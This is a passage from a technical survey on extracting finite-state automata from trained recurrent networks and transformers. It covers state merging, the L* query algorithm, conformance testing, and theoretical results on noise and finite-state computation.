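Merrill and Tsilivis avoid choosing K by starting with a machine that has too many states and merging them, a strategy borrowed from programs that learn grammars from examples. Their method first builds a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct beginning of the sample strings. The strings 00 and 01, for instance, give four states: one each for the empty string, 0, 00 and 01. Each state stores the network's yes-or-no answer and hidden state after reading that beginning.

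The program then merges two states if the network gives the same answer in both and their hidden states satisfy

cos(h₁, h₂) > 1 − κ

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and κ is a small tolerance. The merged state takes over the arrows of both, and so the tree acquires loops and can process strings that were not in the sample. Finally, the program minimizes the machine.

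Two states that give the same answer now can give different answers after the same continuation. In grammar 7, for example, 0 and 010 are both acceptable, but only 0 remains acceptable when 10 is added. The program merges states without checking continuations, so it relies on the hidden states being different whenever some continuation would lead to different answers.

The tolerance κ thus has much the same role as K, and the safest setting is again the one that leaves too many states. On grammar 2, a κ of 0.5 merged too much and gave a machine that accepted only the empty string. At 0.4 the machine was nearly minimal. At 0.01 it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimization removed.

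Theory also supports such a small κ. In a saturated tanh network, every hidden value is close to −1 or 1, so the hidden states sit near the corners of a cube. With 100 hidden units, two corners that differ in a single unit have a cosine similarity of 0.98. When κ is 0.01, two states merge only if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.99, so only states near the same corner merge.

Merrill and Tsilivis recovered the correct DFA for grammars 1 to 6 in all five runs, using 300 sample strings of ten symbols each. On grammar 7 they succeeded in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.62%, while k-means reached 57%, little better than chance. But the network's designer or analyst supplies the sample strings, and half of them belonged to the target language. For a network whose language is unknown, an analyst would have to find informative strings some other way.

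Longer training made extraction easier. Merrill and Tsilivis compared a network for grammar 6 after two and after 20 passes through the training data. The network already classified every test string correctly after two passes, but extracting a correct DFA took far fewer sample strings after 20. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states before minimization also tended to fall as training continued. Merrill and Tsilivis suspected that training itself was merging the network's states.

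### Watching a parity machine form

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, examined this merging directly. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on parity, using all bit strings of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after every pass through the data. Their extraction rule is simple: each string's hidden state is a state of the automaton, and two of them count as the same state if the distance between them is below 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation.

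At first the network's small random weights gave an automaton with few states and arbitrary outputs. The automaton then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string, which amounts to memorising the training data. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every arrow led to an existing state. At that point the error on longer strings dropped suddenly, and at the same time for all lengths. Van Rossem and Saxe tested strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times the length of the longest training string.

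Hidden states can merge even though the training objective doesn't reward correct answers on strings longer than ten symbols. Suppose two strings should receive the same answer, and the network already answers correctly on one of them. Nearby hidden states produce similar outputs, so moving the other string's hidden state towards the first string's improves its output. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network in whatever direction reduces the error fastest, can therefore pull the two states together.

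van Rossem and Saxe put this into a simplified model of two nearby hidden states, in which training can move both of them freely and can also adjust the map from hidden states to outputs. Let D be the squared distance between them. After training, the model gives

D = a/2 + √(a²/4 + b²)

a = D₀ − rN(E₀/D₀)

Here D₀ is the squared distance before training, E₀ is the average squared difference between the two predicted outputs before training, N is the number of continuations in the training data, and r is how fast the hidden states adjust relative to the output map. The term b measures how much the correct outputs differ over those continuations.

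If any correct outputs differ, b is positive, so D is too and the states stay apart. If all of them agree, b is zero, and D equals a when a is positive and 0 when a is negative. So two states merge only if a is negative and they agree on every continuation in the training data, which is Myhill-Nerode equivalence restricted to that data. More data lowers the value of a. Smaller initial weights also help states merge, because each step through the network then shrinks the distance between hidden states, so the hidden states for long strings start out very close together.

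The experiments fit the model well. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every continuation. Pairs that included a short string tended not to merge, as the model predicts, so the final automaton had many more than two states, but minimization reduced it to the two-state parity machine. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training data, but accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% at a sharp boundary.

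Because the extraction rule uses a fixed distance threshold, it would also have reported mergers if all the hidden states had moved closer together. van Rossem and Saxe checked for this and found that the average distance between hidden states never fell during training. Their model explains the early tree less completely. It can produce pairs that move apart before they merge, but only if their hidden states adjust at different speeds, and it leaves out noise and interactions among more than two states. They found similar results with tanh units and on randomly generated machines, though none of these machines had more than seven states.

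The redundant states matter for interpretation because the trained network distinguishes many histories that the minimal DFA treats as the same, even though this DFA correctly describes the network's answers.

### Networks built for extraction

Some researchers first change the network to make its states discrete. Koul, Greydanus and Fern did this for game-playing networks in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2019). They trained small networks called quantized bottlenecks to compress a vector into a short code, whose entries can take only a few values, and then reconstruct the vector. They inserted one bottleneck for the hidden state and another for the game observations. Because both now pass through the codes, the analyst can read off a machine by recording which code follows which. After minimization, a perfect policy for the Atari game Pong needed only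 three memory states and ten distinct observations.

The machine describes the altered network, and the less the bottlenecks changed the network's play, the better the machine describes the original. Danesh, Koul and colleagues argued in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2021) that minimization can merge states with different meanings and so hide how a policy makes its decisions. For example, the minimal machine for the modulo-4 counter in the first section doesn't show that the circuit counts to four. Danesh and colleagues instead start from the full machine and simplify it in ways that preserve the points where the policy makes a choice.

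In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) train an Elman network on examples so that they can extract a finite-state transducer from it, after which they no longer need the network. A finite-state transducer is like a Mealy machine, except that each transition can output several symbols or none. Transducers are fast and compact enough for phone keyboards, but experts took about 40 hours to write one by hand for a language's word endings.

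They make three changes for this purpose. The network predicts each output from its hidden state and the next input symbol, as a Mealy machine does. A penalty during training limits how much the network's update can increase the difference between two hidden states, which makes the network more likely to settle into a few stable ones. And if a k-means cluster has conflicting transitions that each occur often enough, the program splits the cluster with a classifier instead of keeping the most common transition. It then rechecks earlier states, since the split may have created new conflicts there.

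On word inflection, the extracted transducers beat both versions of OSTIA, an established state-merging algorithm, in 21 of 22 languages. They matched the hand-written transducers in two languages. In one of them, Cebuano, both scored 86.5%, but the extracted transducer had 280 states and the expert's had 30. The program had already minimized the extracted transducer, so the extra states reflect differences in behaviour on some inputs, perhaps ones that never occur in the language.

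Results were much worse for converting spelling to pronunciation, with accuracies from 6% to 60%. The network must produce each output before reading the next letter, but that letter can determine the sound, as with the "c" in "cat" and "cent". In a comparison on some of the datasets, networks trained to tell correct from incorrect pairs did about as well as those trained with Ginn and colleagues' objective, which they had expected to produce better-separated states.

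### Numbers as input

All these methods assume a finite alphabet. If the inputs are measurements, almost every input is new, so a table with one column per symbol is impossible. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) labels each arrow with an interval of numbers instead of a symbol. The analyst first divides the possible inputs into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. If four recorded sequences begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, they share one arrow from the start state, labelled with the interval from 1.4 to 3.39.

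The program builds a prefix tree from these intervals and merges states much as Merrill and Tsilivis do. Each state stores a box containing all its recorded hidden states, and the program compares the centres of the boxes.

Input classes, like regions of hidden states, can be too coarse. Suppose a network treats numbers above 5 differently from smaller ones, but the analyst has put all non-negative numbers in one class. Two sequences can then follow the same path through the tree and end with different answers. Slimi and colleagues treat such contradictions as a sign that the analyst should try finer classes, though they can detect only contradictions that occur in the recorded sequences.

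The method was tested on numeric versions of the Tomita grammars, with numbers from 0 to 10 replacing one symbol and negative numbers down to −10 replacing the other. For all seven languages, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on every test sequence and had as many states as those for the binary versions. These languages depend only on the sign of each number, so two classes of input are enough. For a network trained on real measurements, the analyst would have to find the relevant boundaries in the inputs as well as in the hidden states.

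## Extracting automata by querying the network

Clustering starts from a network's hidden states and assumes that similar ones behave alike. The L* algorithm, which Angluin (1987) introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, instead learns an unknown DFA from its behaviour, by checking whether it accepts certain strings and occasionally testing a complete guess. Weiss and colleagues replaced the unknown DFA with a trained network.

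### How L* builds a machine

L* sends two kinds of query to a source of answers called the teacher. A membership query is a single string, which the teacher answers with yes or no. An equivalence query is a whole DFA, called the hypothesis. The teacher either confirms that the hypothesis is correct or returns a counterexample, a string that the hypothesis classifies wrongly.

L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for an input history, each column for a continuation, and each entry shows whether the history followed by the continuation is acceptable. Some histories are candidate states. The table also has a row for each candidate followed by each possible next symbol, and these rows determine the transitions between states.

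If two histories have different rows, they are not Myhill-Nerode equivalent, because one of the columns separates them. If their rows are the same, a continuation that isn't in the table yet may still separate them. L* builds a hypothesis only once the table meets two conditions:

- **Closed:** every candidate followed by one symbol has the same row as some candidate. Otherwise, an arrow would lead to a state that doesn't exist.
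- **Consistent:** if two candidates have the same row, they still have the same row after any one symbol. Otherwise, a single state would need two arrows for that symbol.

For example, suppose the language consists of bit strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by 3. L* starts with the empty string as its only candidate and its only continuation. The empty string and 0 are in the language, but 1 is not. No candidate has the same row as 1, so the table isn't closed, and L* makes 1 a candidate. Its extensions, 10 and 11, are not in the language either, so their rows match that of 1 and the table is now closed. It is also consistent, because no two candidates share a row. The first hypothesis has two states and accepts exactly the strings that contain no 1s.

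The teacher returns the counterexample 111, and L* makes all its beginnings candidates, which adds 11 and 111. Now 1 and 11 have the same row, but another 1 turns them into 11, which is unacceptable, and 111, which is acceptable. The table is inconsistent. The continuation 1 separates the two histories, so L* adds it as a column:

| History | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty (candidate) | yes | no |
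| 1 (candidate) | no | no |
| 11 (candidate) | no | yes |
| 111 (candidate) | yes | no |
| 0 | yes | no |
| 10 | no | no |
| 110 | no | yes |
| 1110 | yes | no |
| 1111 | no | no |

The candidates have three different rows, so the new hypothesis has three states, one for each remainder. The row for 111 matches the row for the empty string, so a third 1 leads back to the start state. The second equivalence query confirms this machine, after 14 membership queries in all.

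If some DFA recognises the language, L* returns the smallest one. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. The problem is much harder when the learner can't choose the strings. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) notes that finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed list of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

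### A network as the teacher

To answer a membership query, the analyst only has to run the network on the string. The analyst can't answer an equivalence query this way, because each run classifies only one string and there are infinitely many on which the network might differ from the hypothesis.

Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries approximately, by comparing the hypothesis with a rough partition of the network's hidden states. Unlike the partitions in the previous section, this one changes during extraction. The program runs the network and the hypothesis side by side:

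1. Feed both the same strings, shortest first. Whenever the network enters a new region, record the hypothesis's current state, and don't search beyond a region that the search has already visited.
2. If the network and the hypothesis disagree on a string, return it to L* as a counterexample.
3. If the network re-enters a region while the hypothesis is in a different state from the recorded one, find a continuation that separates the two hypothesis states. Run the network on both histories followed by that continuation.
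4. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either string, return that string as a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region combines histories that the network treats differently, so split the region and search again.
5. If the search ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

Suppose a network has learned to count 1s modulo 3, and its hidden states form one cluster for each remainder. L* has just produced its two-state hypothesis, and the partition still has only one region. The empty string and the string 1 both lead to this region but to different hypothesis states. The hypothesis classifies both strings as the network does, so the program splits the region.

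The result depends on where the new boundary falls. If it leaves remainder 2 on the same side as remainder 0, the string 11 causes another conflict, and a second split gives each cluster its own region. The search then reaches 111, which the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects, so L* receives its counterexample. But if the boundary leaves remainder 2 with remainder 1, the search stops at 11 because it has already visited that region, and it accepts the wrong machine without finding a conflict.

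Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against stopping too early. The first split cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most, which allows 1,024 regions. Later splits add one region each, using a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the points on either side. The program also tries a few known or random strings before it accepts a hypothesis. When they left out both the large first split and the random strings, the program usually accepted L*'s first hypothesis. The resulting DFAs typically had about two states and agreed with their networks on only 54% to 75% of strings.

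A poor partition can end the extraction too soon, but it can't add unnecessary states, because L* adds a state only when the network's answers distinguish two input histories. In a clustering method, by contrast, a badly placed boundary can create unnecessary states that minimization doesn't remove.

Other partitions can serve the same purpose. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, for example, divide the hidden states with hyperplanes when they answer equivalence queries.

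### Speed and accuracy

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, the gated networks from which Wang and colleagues had failed to extract a correct DFA for two of the seven Tomita grammars. Weiss's group trained a GRU with 50 hidden units on each grammar, and the method recovered the correct DFA from each network in under a second.

They then generated 30 random DFAs with five or ten states and alphabets of three or five letters. They trained six two-layer networks on each, with 50, 100 or 500 hidden units, and gave each extraction about 30 seconds. In every group of networks with perfect test scores, the extracted DFAs agreed with the networks on all the test strings, including random strings of 1,000 symbols.

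Here are the average results for ten LSTMs with 500 hidden units, each trained on a different ten-state language:

| Method | Time | States | Agreement with the network at length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* with a changing partition | 16 s | 10 | 100% |
| k-means, best of seven values of K | 251 s | 11.6 | 89% |
| Grid, two intervals per unit | 503 s (stopped) | 64,720 | none of the strings had a complete path |

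The comparison may be a little unfair to k-means. Weiss and colleagues tried values of K up to 31, and the best value for these networks averaged 28, so a larger K might have done better. On GRUs trained on five-state languages, k-means was about as accurate as L*. The grid had too many regions to explore.

The sizes of the extracted DFAs can also reveal errors in the networks. GRUs with 100 hidden units had test scores that round to 100% on the ten-state languages, but the DFAs extracted from them averaged 23 states. L* always builds the smallest DFA that fits the network's outputs so far, so if that DFA has more than ten states, the network must have misclassified at least one string.

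L* works much less well on networks that have learned their language badly, because it treats every error the network makes as part of the language. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on languages defined by ten-state automata over a ten-letter alphabet, and the networks' test scores stayed below 80%. For LSTMs with 50 hidden units, 50 seconds of extraction gave DFAs with 116 states on average, which agreed with the networks on 85% of strings of 1,000 symbols. After 1,000 seconds, the DFAs had 810 states and agreed on 90%.

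Most of the extra time went into filling observation tables. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, while every 1,000-second run spent at least 314 seconds working out a single new hypothesis. The final partitions had about 1,030 regions, only a few more than the 1,024 that the first split allows, so gradually refining the partition contributed little in these runs.

### Errors that the test set missed

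Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. The search for counterexamples found in 1.6 seconds that the network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign, and soon found "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds. The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings, so the perfect test score was weak evidence of how the network would classify other kinds of string.

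The extracted DFA failed to describe this network. The last complete hypothesis had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training set. The analysts learned more from a few short counterexamples than from the DFA.

In another experiment, from their original 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with lowercase letters scattered among them. The network again had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed exactly the intended DFA, and an analyst could easily have stopped there, too soon. Another 85 seconds of comparison with the partition revealed that the network accepts "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. By the 400-second limit, the DFA had grown to 118 states and agreed with the network on all the training strings and more than 99.9% of random ones.

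The 118-state DFA describes the network more accurately than the small one does, although the small one is closer to what the network's trainers wanted. The same distinction applies to the clustered DFAs that outperformed their networks on long strings, but here the method itself detected the difference.

Weiss and colleagues also tried their method on balanced parentheses with letters in between, a language that no DFA can recognise. Each new hypothesis handled one more level of nesting, and each counterexample showed that the network could go deeper. On a GRU, the method reached eight levels before it found an unbalanced string that the network accepts, even though the network had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. Any of the earlier DFAs, seen alone, would have looked like a complete finite-state rule, although its nesting limit reflected only how far the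 search had got.

### Choosing test strings without looking inside

The partition method needs access to hidden states. In 2018, Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine proposed an approach that needs only the network's outputs and tests each hypothesis on random strings. Weiss and colleagues found that this works for the Tomita grammars, though it takes about ten seconds per grammar. It does badly when counterexamples are rare. On the GRU trained on balanced parentheses, random sampling reached only two levels of nesting in 400 seconds.

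Sampling strings using the probabilities a network assigns finds acceptable strings more easily, but they can be too long for L*. Weiss and colleagues tried this on a language model trained on three kinds of brackets. Sampling produced a 57-symbol counterexample in under a second, but L* then failed to complete another hypothesis within the time limit. For this reason, their partition method returns the shortest counterexample available.

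Conformance testing is a more systematic way to choose strings. It comes from software testing, where engineers check whether a program behaves like a given state machine. A typical test string starts with a prefix that takes the hypothesis to one of its states, continues with a few more symbols, and ends with a suffix that should reveal which state the system is in. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues combine L* with such tests and report that the tests detected faulty generalisation that other extraction methods had missed.

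Balanced parentheses show why the hypothesis is useful for choosing tests. Suppose the current hypothesis handles two levels of nesting, and the shortest counterexample is ((())). With 26 letters and two parentheses, a random string of six symbols has about one chance in 482 million of being this one. A conformance test can start with ((, which leads to the deepest state, add the detour (), and end with )), which checks that the system is still at depth two. Trying every detour of up to two symbols from each of the hypothesis's four states, with three possible endings, takes fewer than 10,000 tests. These tests would still miss an error that appears only after a longer detour.

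The learning algorithm affects how much the result depends on these tests. KV, an alternative to L* by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, stores its observations in a tree. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) explain that L* takes fewer rounds than KV to reach a final model and depends less on testing. That is an advantage with networks, where equivalence queries are the unreliable part. But L* also needs more membership queries, which slowed Weiss and colleagues' runs. For larger machines, they suggest TTT, an algorithm that needs fewer.

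Sometimes the analyst only needs to know whether a network ever breaks a particular rule. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that checks each L* hypothesis against the rule before looking for other errors. If the hypothesis accepts a forbidden string, the method runs the network on that string. If the network also accepts it, the analyst has found a violation. Otherwise, L* has a new counterexample. Loops in the hypothesis can also help find more violations, because repeating a loop often produces further strings that the network wrongly accepts.

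An analyst can also limit the learning in advance. Mayr and colleagues do this with Bounded-L*, a version of L* whose DFA only approximates the network. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025) includes Bounded-L* in its survey of testing methods that learn a model of the system.

### Language models and tolerance

A language model gives probabilities for the next symbol instead of a yes or no. Weiss and colleagues turned one into a classifier that accepts a string if the model gives every symbol, and the end marker, at least a chosen threshold probability. They applied this to a GRU trained only on correctly nested strings with three kinds of brackets, using a threshold of 0.01. The first 24 hypotheses handled nesting steadily better. The 25th had 47 states, up from 26, and showed that the classifier accepts [([a]]), where the brackets don't match. A different threshold would define a different language,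 so the extracted DFA describes the model and the threshold together.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, extract a probabilistic DFA, which moves between states like an ordinary DFA but has a probability for each next symbol in every state. The observation table holds the network's probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

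Each entry is the probability of the last symbol in a string, given everything before it. The probability of the whole string wouldn't work, because nearly all long strings have probabilities close to zero and would look alike.

Comparing rows exactly wouldn't work either, because a network almost never gives exactly the same probabilities after two different histories. Weiss and colleagues therefore treat two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t. This creates a problem that ordinary L* doesn't have, because matching is no longer transitive. If t is 0.1 and three histories give the next symbol probabilities of 0.30, 0.38 and 0.46, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 0.16.

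The program first groups histories roughly by similarity, then splits groups until all the histories in a group match each other and lead to the same next group on each symbol. In the example, the middle history could be grouped with either neighbour. Unlike a minimal DFA, the extracted machine is not unique, because the analyst's choice of t and the program's choice of grouping can both affect which states appear.

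To answer an equivalence query, the program samples strings from both the network and the hypothesis and compares the two models' predictions after every symbol. Weiss and colleagues report that the resulting machines often predicted the next symbol better than ones extracted from the same networks by spectral learning, which builds a weighted automaton by factoring matrices of the network's outputs. Spectral learning can also return values that don't form a valid probability distribution.

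### Querying a transformer

L* needs only the network's outputs for the strings it queries, so it can be used on a transformer too. The partition method also needs a vector that acts as a state, and for this Adriaensen and Maene use the transformer's last activations before its output. The transformer computes this vector from the whole string w at once, so the vector corresponds to d(s0, w), the result of the extended transition function, with no intermediate steps.

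The extracted machines are Moore machines instead of DFAs, because researchers train transformers to output many kinds of label, such as the number of the current state or the set of symbols that may come next. The only change to L* is that its table holds these labels instead of yes or no.

Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers, with vectors of 16 numbers at each position, to output the current state of a small DFA. The training strings had 32 symbols and the test strings had 100. They trained three transformers on each of seven languages. The program recovered the target machine from 19 of the 21 transformers, usually in a fraction of a second. They conclude that the program recovers the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language.

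Their parity results show that the converse doesn't hold. On average, the parity transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and near the end of the test strings they were right only 46% of the time. The program still extracted the correct parity machine from two of the three transformers, because it searches short strings, on which they were still accurate, and nothing in those results triggered a longer search. An analyst who saw only the extracted machine would conclude that the transformer can compute parity.

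### Missing reject states

Some of these languages need a reject state, like the "dead" state in some of the Tomita machines. A DFA for strings of only 1s enters this state when it reads a 0. If the transformer is trained only on acceptable strings, none of its training examples reach this state.

Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on such positive-only sets to see what they would learn instead. For the language of strings containing only 1s, the transformers scored 0% on the final positions of the test strings, while the extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions perfectly. Each of these machines was the target machine without its reject state, so it had a single state and stayed there on every input. For two languages whose target machines have no reject state, positive examples were enough, and the program recovered the target from all six transformers.

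The transformers had learned a simple rule that fits all their training data. The extracted machine shows this rule and so explains the failure, which a low test score only detects.

A common scoring method can hide the same failure. In character prediction, a model lists which symbols may come next and whether the string may end. Under a measure called sequence accuracy, the model counts as accepting a string if it marked each symbol as valid before that symbol appeared and marked the end of the string as a valid place to stop. Once the model has marked a symbol in the string as invalid, its later predictions don't affect the result.

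Adriaensen and Maene illustrate this with a machine that moves along a row of squares. With two squares, a 0 moves it right and a 1 moves it left, and it stays put if there is no square in that direction. Suppose the model labels 0 as the only valid symbol on the left square and 1 as the only valid symbol on the right, and allows the string to end on the left. It then gets perfect sequence accuracy for the language of repeated 01s. But after the invalid string 011, the machine is on the left square, where it predicts that the string may end or continue with a 0. The correct machine would be in its reject state, where no continuation is valid. The score is perfect even though the two machines have different states and would give different answers to a direct query about whether 011 is acceptable.

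### Extraction through a stand-in network

A transformer has no state that it updates symbol by symbol, so Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first train a recurrent network to imitate it, matching both the transformer's answers and the vector from which it computes them. They then apply Weiss and colleagues' method to the recurrent network.

They tested the procedure on BERT-type transformers trained on 16 regular languages. For eight of the languages, the final DFA agreed with the transformer on every test string. In all eight, the transformer had learned the language perfectly. The agreement was lower where the transformer had learned little:

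| Language | Transformer matches the language | Stand-in matches the transformer | DFA matches the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 000 (Tomita 4) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Even numbers of 0s and of 1s (Tomita 5) | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The parity row is hard to explain because the stand-in agreed with the transformer no more often than chance, yet the DFA extracted from it agreed with the transformer almost perfectly. If the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer, a one-state DFA could match it by luck, but that would not show that the procedure had recovered anything through the stand-in.

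For the binary numbers divisible by 3, the extracted DFA had around 30 states, although the language needs only three. Zhang and colleagues take such large machines as evidence that the transformers memorise sequences instead of learning the pattern. The evidence is weak, because this DFA disagrees with the transformer on almost a third of the test strings. Some of its states may also come from the stand-in's own errors, which L* would reproduce just as it would the transformer's.

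Adriaensen and Maene object that the stand-in is unnecessary, since a transformer that recognises a regular language must already represent the state in some form. The extracted states also belong to the stand-in. Its training encourages its final vectors to resemble the transformer's, but it has its own way of updating its vector after each symbol. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these transitions are a "simulation" of how the transformer processes a string. So even if a DFA matches all the transformer's answers, the transformer may not compute them by going through the DFA's states.

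## When continuous dynamics behave like a finite automaton

Soon after researchers began to extract automata from recurrent networks, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that dividing a continuous space into regions can produce a finite-state description of a system that has no finite set of states. Kolen also argued that the description depends on how the observer draws the regions.

### Machines that the observer creates

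Some networks amplify small differences between states. Kolen gave an example with three hidden units and no input symbols, which outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points began to give different outputs at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole area that the network visits in the long run. An analyst who treats the thousand points as one state will find that this state eventually has several successors, and using smaller regions only delays this.

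The choice of regions can also change what kind of machine a system seems to be. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is in the right half and "l" if it is in the left. The record consists of runs of r's, each followed by a run of l's of the same length, give or take one. Across wheels of all speeds, these pairs of runs form a language that no DFA can recognise, because the two counts have to match. A context-free grammar, the kind that handles nested brackets, can describe it. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions instead of two, three counts have to match, and a context-free grammar is no longer enough.

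The example depends on variation in speed as well as on the regions. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs, so the unlimited counting comes from pooling wheels of many speeds. Kolen and Pollack get a similar result from one wheel, but its speed drifts chaotically, and that drift supplies the variety.

A wheel also takes no input, which makes it easy to redescribe. A recurrent network takes input, so a faithful FSM must give the right next state for every symbol in every reachable hidden state. Many arbitrary descriptions fail this test, but more than one description can pass.

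### One network, many faithful machines

Take a network with a single hidden value that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each input bit:

h(t+1) = (h(t) + x(t))/2

Each step shifts the binary digits of h one place to the right and writes the new bit directly after the point. The first digit after the point is therefore the last symbol read, the second is the symbol before it, and so on. For example, after the input 011, h is 0.110 in binary, or 0.75.

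Splitting the range from 0 to 1 into two halves gives a two-state machine that stores the last symbol. More generally, splitting it into 2^k equal cells gives a machine that stores the last k symbols, with exact transitions for every k. There is no finest partition, because doubling the number of cells always adds another symbol of memory.

Three equal cells give a different kind of machine:

| Current cell | Next on 0 | Next on 1 |
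|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 (low) | low | middle |
| 1/3 to 2/3 (middle) | low | high |
| 2/3 to 1 (high) | middle | high |

This machine is a counter that goes up on a 1 and down on a 0, and stops at either end. Its transitions are also exact. An analyst who started with thirds would conclude that the network keeps a rough tally, while one who started with quarters would conclude that it stores a short history.

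A network's outputs can show whether it behaves like a finite automaton. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) first divide the hidden states into two regions, those the classifier accepts and those it rejects. They then repeatedly split any region whose members go to different regions on the same symbol. They proved that once the machine with these regions as its states is deterministic, it models the network exactly and no further splits occur.

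Suppose the classifier on the halving network answers "yes" when h is at least 0.3. After a 0, h is at least 0.3 only if it was at least 0.6 before, so the procedure adds a cut at 0.6. That cut requires one at 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.8, which leads back to 0.6. The procedure stops with six regions, and the network's language needs exactly six states. With a threshold of 1/√2, whose binary digits never settle into a repeating pattern, the procedure keeps adding cuts forever and no DFA recognises the language. The network's answers therefore remove much of the observer's freedom in choosing regions, but they don't guarantee a finite machine.

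The halving network has learned nothing, yet its hidden states group histories by their most recent symbols. Peter Tiňo and colleagues showed in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004) that ordinary recurrent networks with small random weights also do this before any training. If the weights are small enough that every step at least halves the distance between hidden states, then after two histories share ten symbols, their hidden states are at least a thousand times closer together than before. Clustering those states gives a tidy machine whose states reflect recent input. Tidy clusters are therefore weak evidence that training has created states, unless a machine extracted from the untrained network is different.

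### Noise and the size of regions

The main theoretical reply to Kolen came from Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*. Casey proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation robustly must organise its hidden states to mimic the states of the minimal DFA. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a section of an online textbook, explains what this requires. Each DFA state s has its own closed region R(s) with a nonempty interior, no two regions overlap, and

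f(h, x) is in R(d(s, x)) for every h in R(s)

where f is the network's update and d is the DFA's transition function. Some hidden states may belong to no region.

The made-up parity network from the first section, which multiplies h by 3 or −3 and applies tanh, meets this condition by a wide margin. Let the "even" region contain every h of at least 0.5 and the "odd" region every h of at most −0.5. From any h in either region, the next h has an absolute value of at least 0.905. Noise could therefore shift h by up to 0.4 after every step without ever changing an answer. In the drifting version, a shift of only 0.01 per step eventually caused an error.

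A counting argument shows why noise leads to finitely many states. Suppose the network must never make a mistake, even when noise shifts each of its d hidden values by up to ε. If two histories could lead to the same noisy hidden state, the network would process them identically from then on, so they must be Myhill-Nerode equivalent. Histories that are not equivalent therefore need separate cubes of side 2ε. If the values lie between −1 and 1 before the noise, at most (1 + 1/ε)^d such cubes fit. This allows 121 states with two units and ε = 0.1, but about 10^200 with a hundred units and ε = 0.01, so a machine that is proven finite may still be too large for anyone to read.

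In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen pointed out an error in Casey's original proof that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations. The proof assumed that a closed, bounded space has room for only finitely many separate regions with interiors. But infinitely many can fit between 0 and 1, such as the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. The proof needs the regions to have a minimum size, which the noise provides in the argument above. Casey published a repaired proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998).

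Maass and Orponen proved a more general result. Their networks may make mistakes, as long as the probability of a correct answer exceeds one half by some fixed margin on every string. The noise can have almost any smooth distribution and can depend on the hidden state. Such a network can recognise only languages that some DFA recognises. Conversely, they proved that for every such language, some network recognises it without error if the noise is bounded and small enough.

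Noise also limits how finely an analyst can usefully divide the hidden states. The cells of the halving network touch, so even slight noise near 0.5 can hide the last symbol. Changing the update to (h + 2x)/3 leaves gaps between the cells, and histories that differ in their last k symbols end up at least 3^−k apart. If noise adds at most 0.01 per step, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.015, so the last three symbols remain distinguishable (a gap of 0.037) but the last four do not (0.012). The finest reliable partition therefore has eight regions. Coarser machines that remember one or two symbols are still faithful, and an analyst can choose among them only by using the outputs.

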